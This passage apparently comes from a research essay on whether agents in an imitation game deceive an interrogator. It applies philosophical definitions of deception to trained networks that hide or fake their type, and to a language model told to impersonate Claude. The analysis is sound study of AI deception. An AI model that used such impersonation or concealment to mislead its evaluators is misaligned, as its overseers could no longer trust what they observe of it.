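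It is harder to show that the interrogator holds a false belief when copying is complete. An interrogator with even odds may still label ABB blue, because that guess is as good as any other. It then acts as if it believes a false claim, although its estimate doesn't favour blue.

To intend deception in the everyday sense, red would have to represent that it wrote the answer, that the interrogator might come to believe otherwise, and that this belief would be false. Red's critic, like blue's, estimates only how likely each string is to get a blue label, so red wouldn't get more reward by knowing its own type.

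If you moved red's trained network into blue's position, it could keep writing the same strings for the same reward, and the labels would be correct. In the actual game, they are false because of red's position, which red's training objective doesn't refer to. For the same reason, red easily meets the definition's last condition, that the agent doesn't believe the claim. Red doesn't believe that blue wrote red's answer, but there is no sign that red has any belief about who wrote it.

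*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) defines deception by function instead of intent. A trait is deceptive if its function is to cause a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something else. An insect that looks like a twig qualifies because its shape evolved to make predators mistake it for one. Red's ABB could have a similar function if training kept the string because it made the interrogator's network estimate that blue was the author. This account fits red well because it requires only the interrogator, not red, to represent who wrote an answer, and the interrogator's discriminator is built to do that.

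### Hiding red and displaying blue

Artiga and Paternotte don't count hiding the truth as deception. Monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste bad and look alike, so a bird that sees one can't tell which it is. The resemblance conceals the species without giving the bird a false idea of it. Fallis and Lewis likewise distinguish deceiving people from keeping them ignorant, although they note that some researchers count preventing someone from learning the truth as deception.

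In the mimic game, red hides its type if its answer leaves the interrogator's belief in "blue" at 0.5, and displays a false type if the answer raises that belief. Both can leave the interrogator much worse off than an answer that identifies red. If red switches from always writing AB to always writing ABB, the interrogator's accuracy eventually falls from 100% to 50%, even though by then red no longer misleads it. Whether this counts as deception depends on whether you compare the interrogator's belief with what it was before the answer or with what it would have been after an honest answer.

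The red agent that could write longer answers than blue ended up hiding. Under the invented ten-symbol alphabet, it would have written a sixth symbol in 53% of its answers before training. A shorter answer would have raised the interrogator's belief that the agent was blue to 1 / (1 + 0.47) = 0.68. So untrained red already misled the interrogator about half the time, but by accident. As training made the sixth symbol rarer, the short answers were no longer accidental and became deceptive by Fallis and Lewis's standard, though each one misled less than before. Once red stopped using the sixth symbol, it was only withholding evidence of what it could do.

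The red agent with four hidden units is nearly the opposite case. Its unstable answers exposed it, but it could still deceive the interrogator whenever it managed to write blue's fixed string. If it did so in 90% of rounds, each success would raise the interrogator's belief that it was blue to only 0.53. At 60% the belief would rise to 0.63, and at 20% to 0.83. A poor imitator deceives less often, but each success misleads the interrogator more because the interrogator has less reason to expect a copy. Its failed copies reveal its type, so an outcome can be separating and still contain deception.

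Concealment is most clearly deceptive when the interrogator has stopped learning. Suppose it learned its beliefs when red wrote *x* 60% of the time, and red now always writes *x*. Its belief in "blue" will be 0.6 every time red answers, so red misleads it on average, which would be impossible if the interrogator knew the current frequencies. The deception can also continue indefinitely. The same applies to the newcomer that sent false reports to a team that could no longer learn.

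A language model told to impersonate another comes closer to ordinary lying. "I am Claude" has a meaning outside the game, and it is false when Gemini writes it. The interrogator knows it may face an impostor, but that doesn't rule out deception. Fallis and Lewis point out that a bluff at poker can deceive an opponent who knows that players bluff.

The impostor may even deceive by telling the truth, as Gemini did when it admitted to Opus that it was exaggerating its Claude-like manner. Artiga and Paternotte give double bluffing as an example of deception with a true statement. They also say that human intentions can give an utterance its function, so the experimenters' instruction could make the impersonation deceptive even if the model has no intention of its own.

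The experimenters could test for such an intention by telling the model that the interrogator will accept it whatever it writes. If the model then stopped playing its part, that would suggest it had been trying to influence the verdict. If it continued, it might just be following its instructions to do so.
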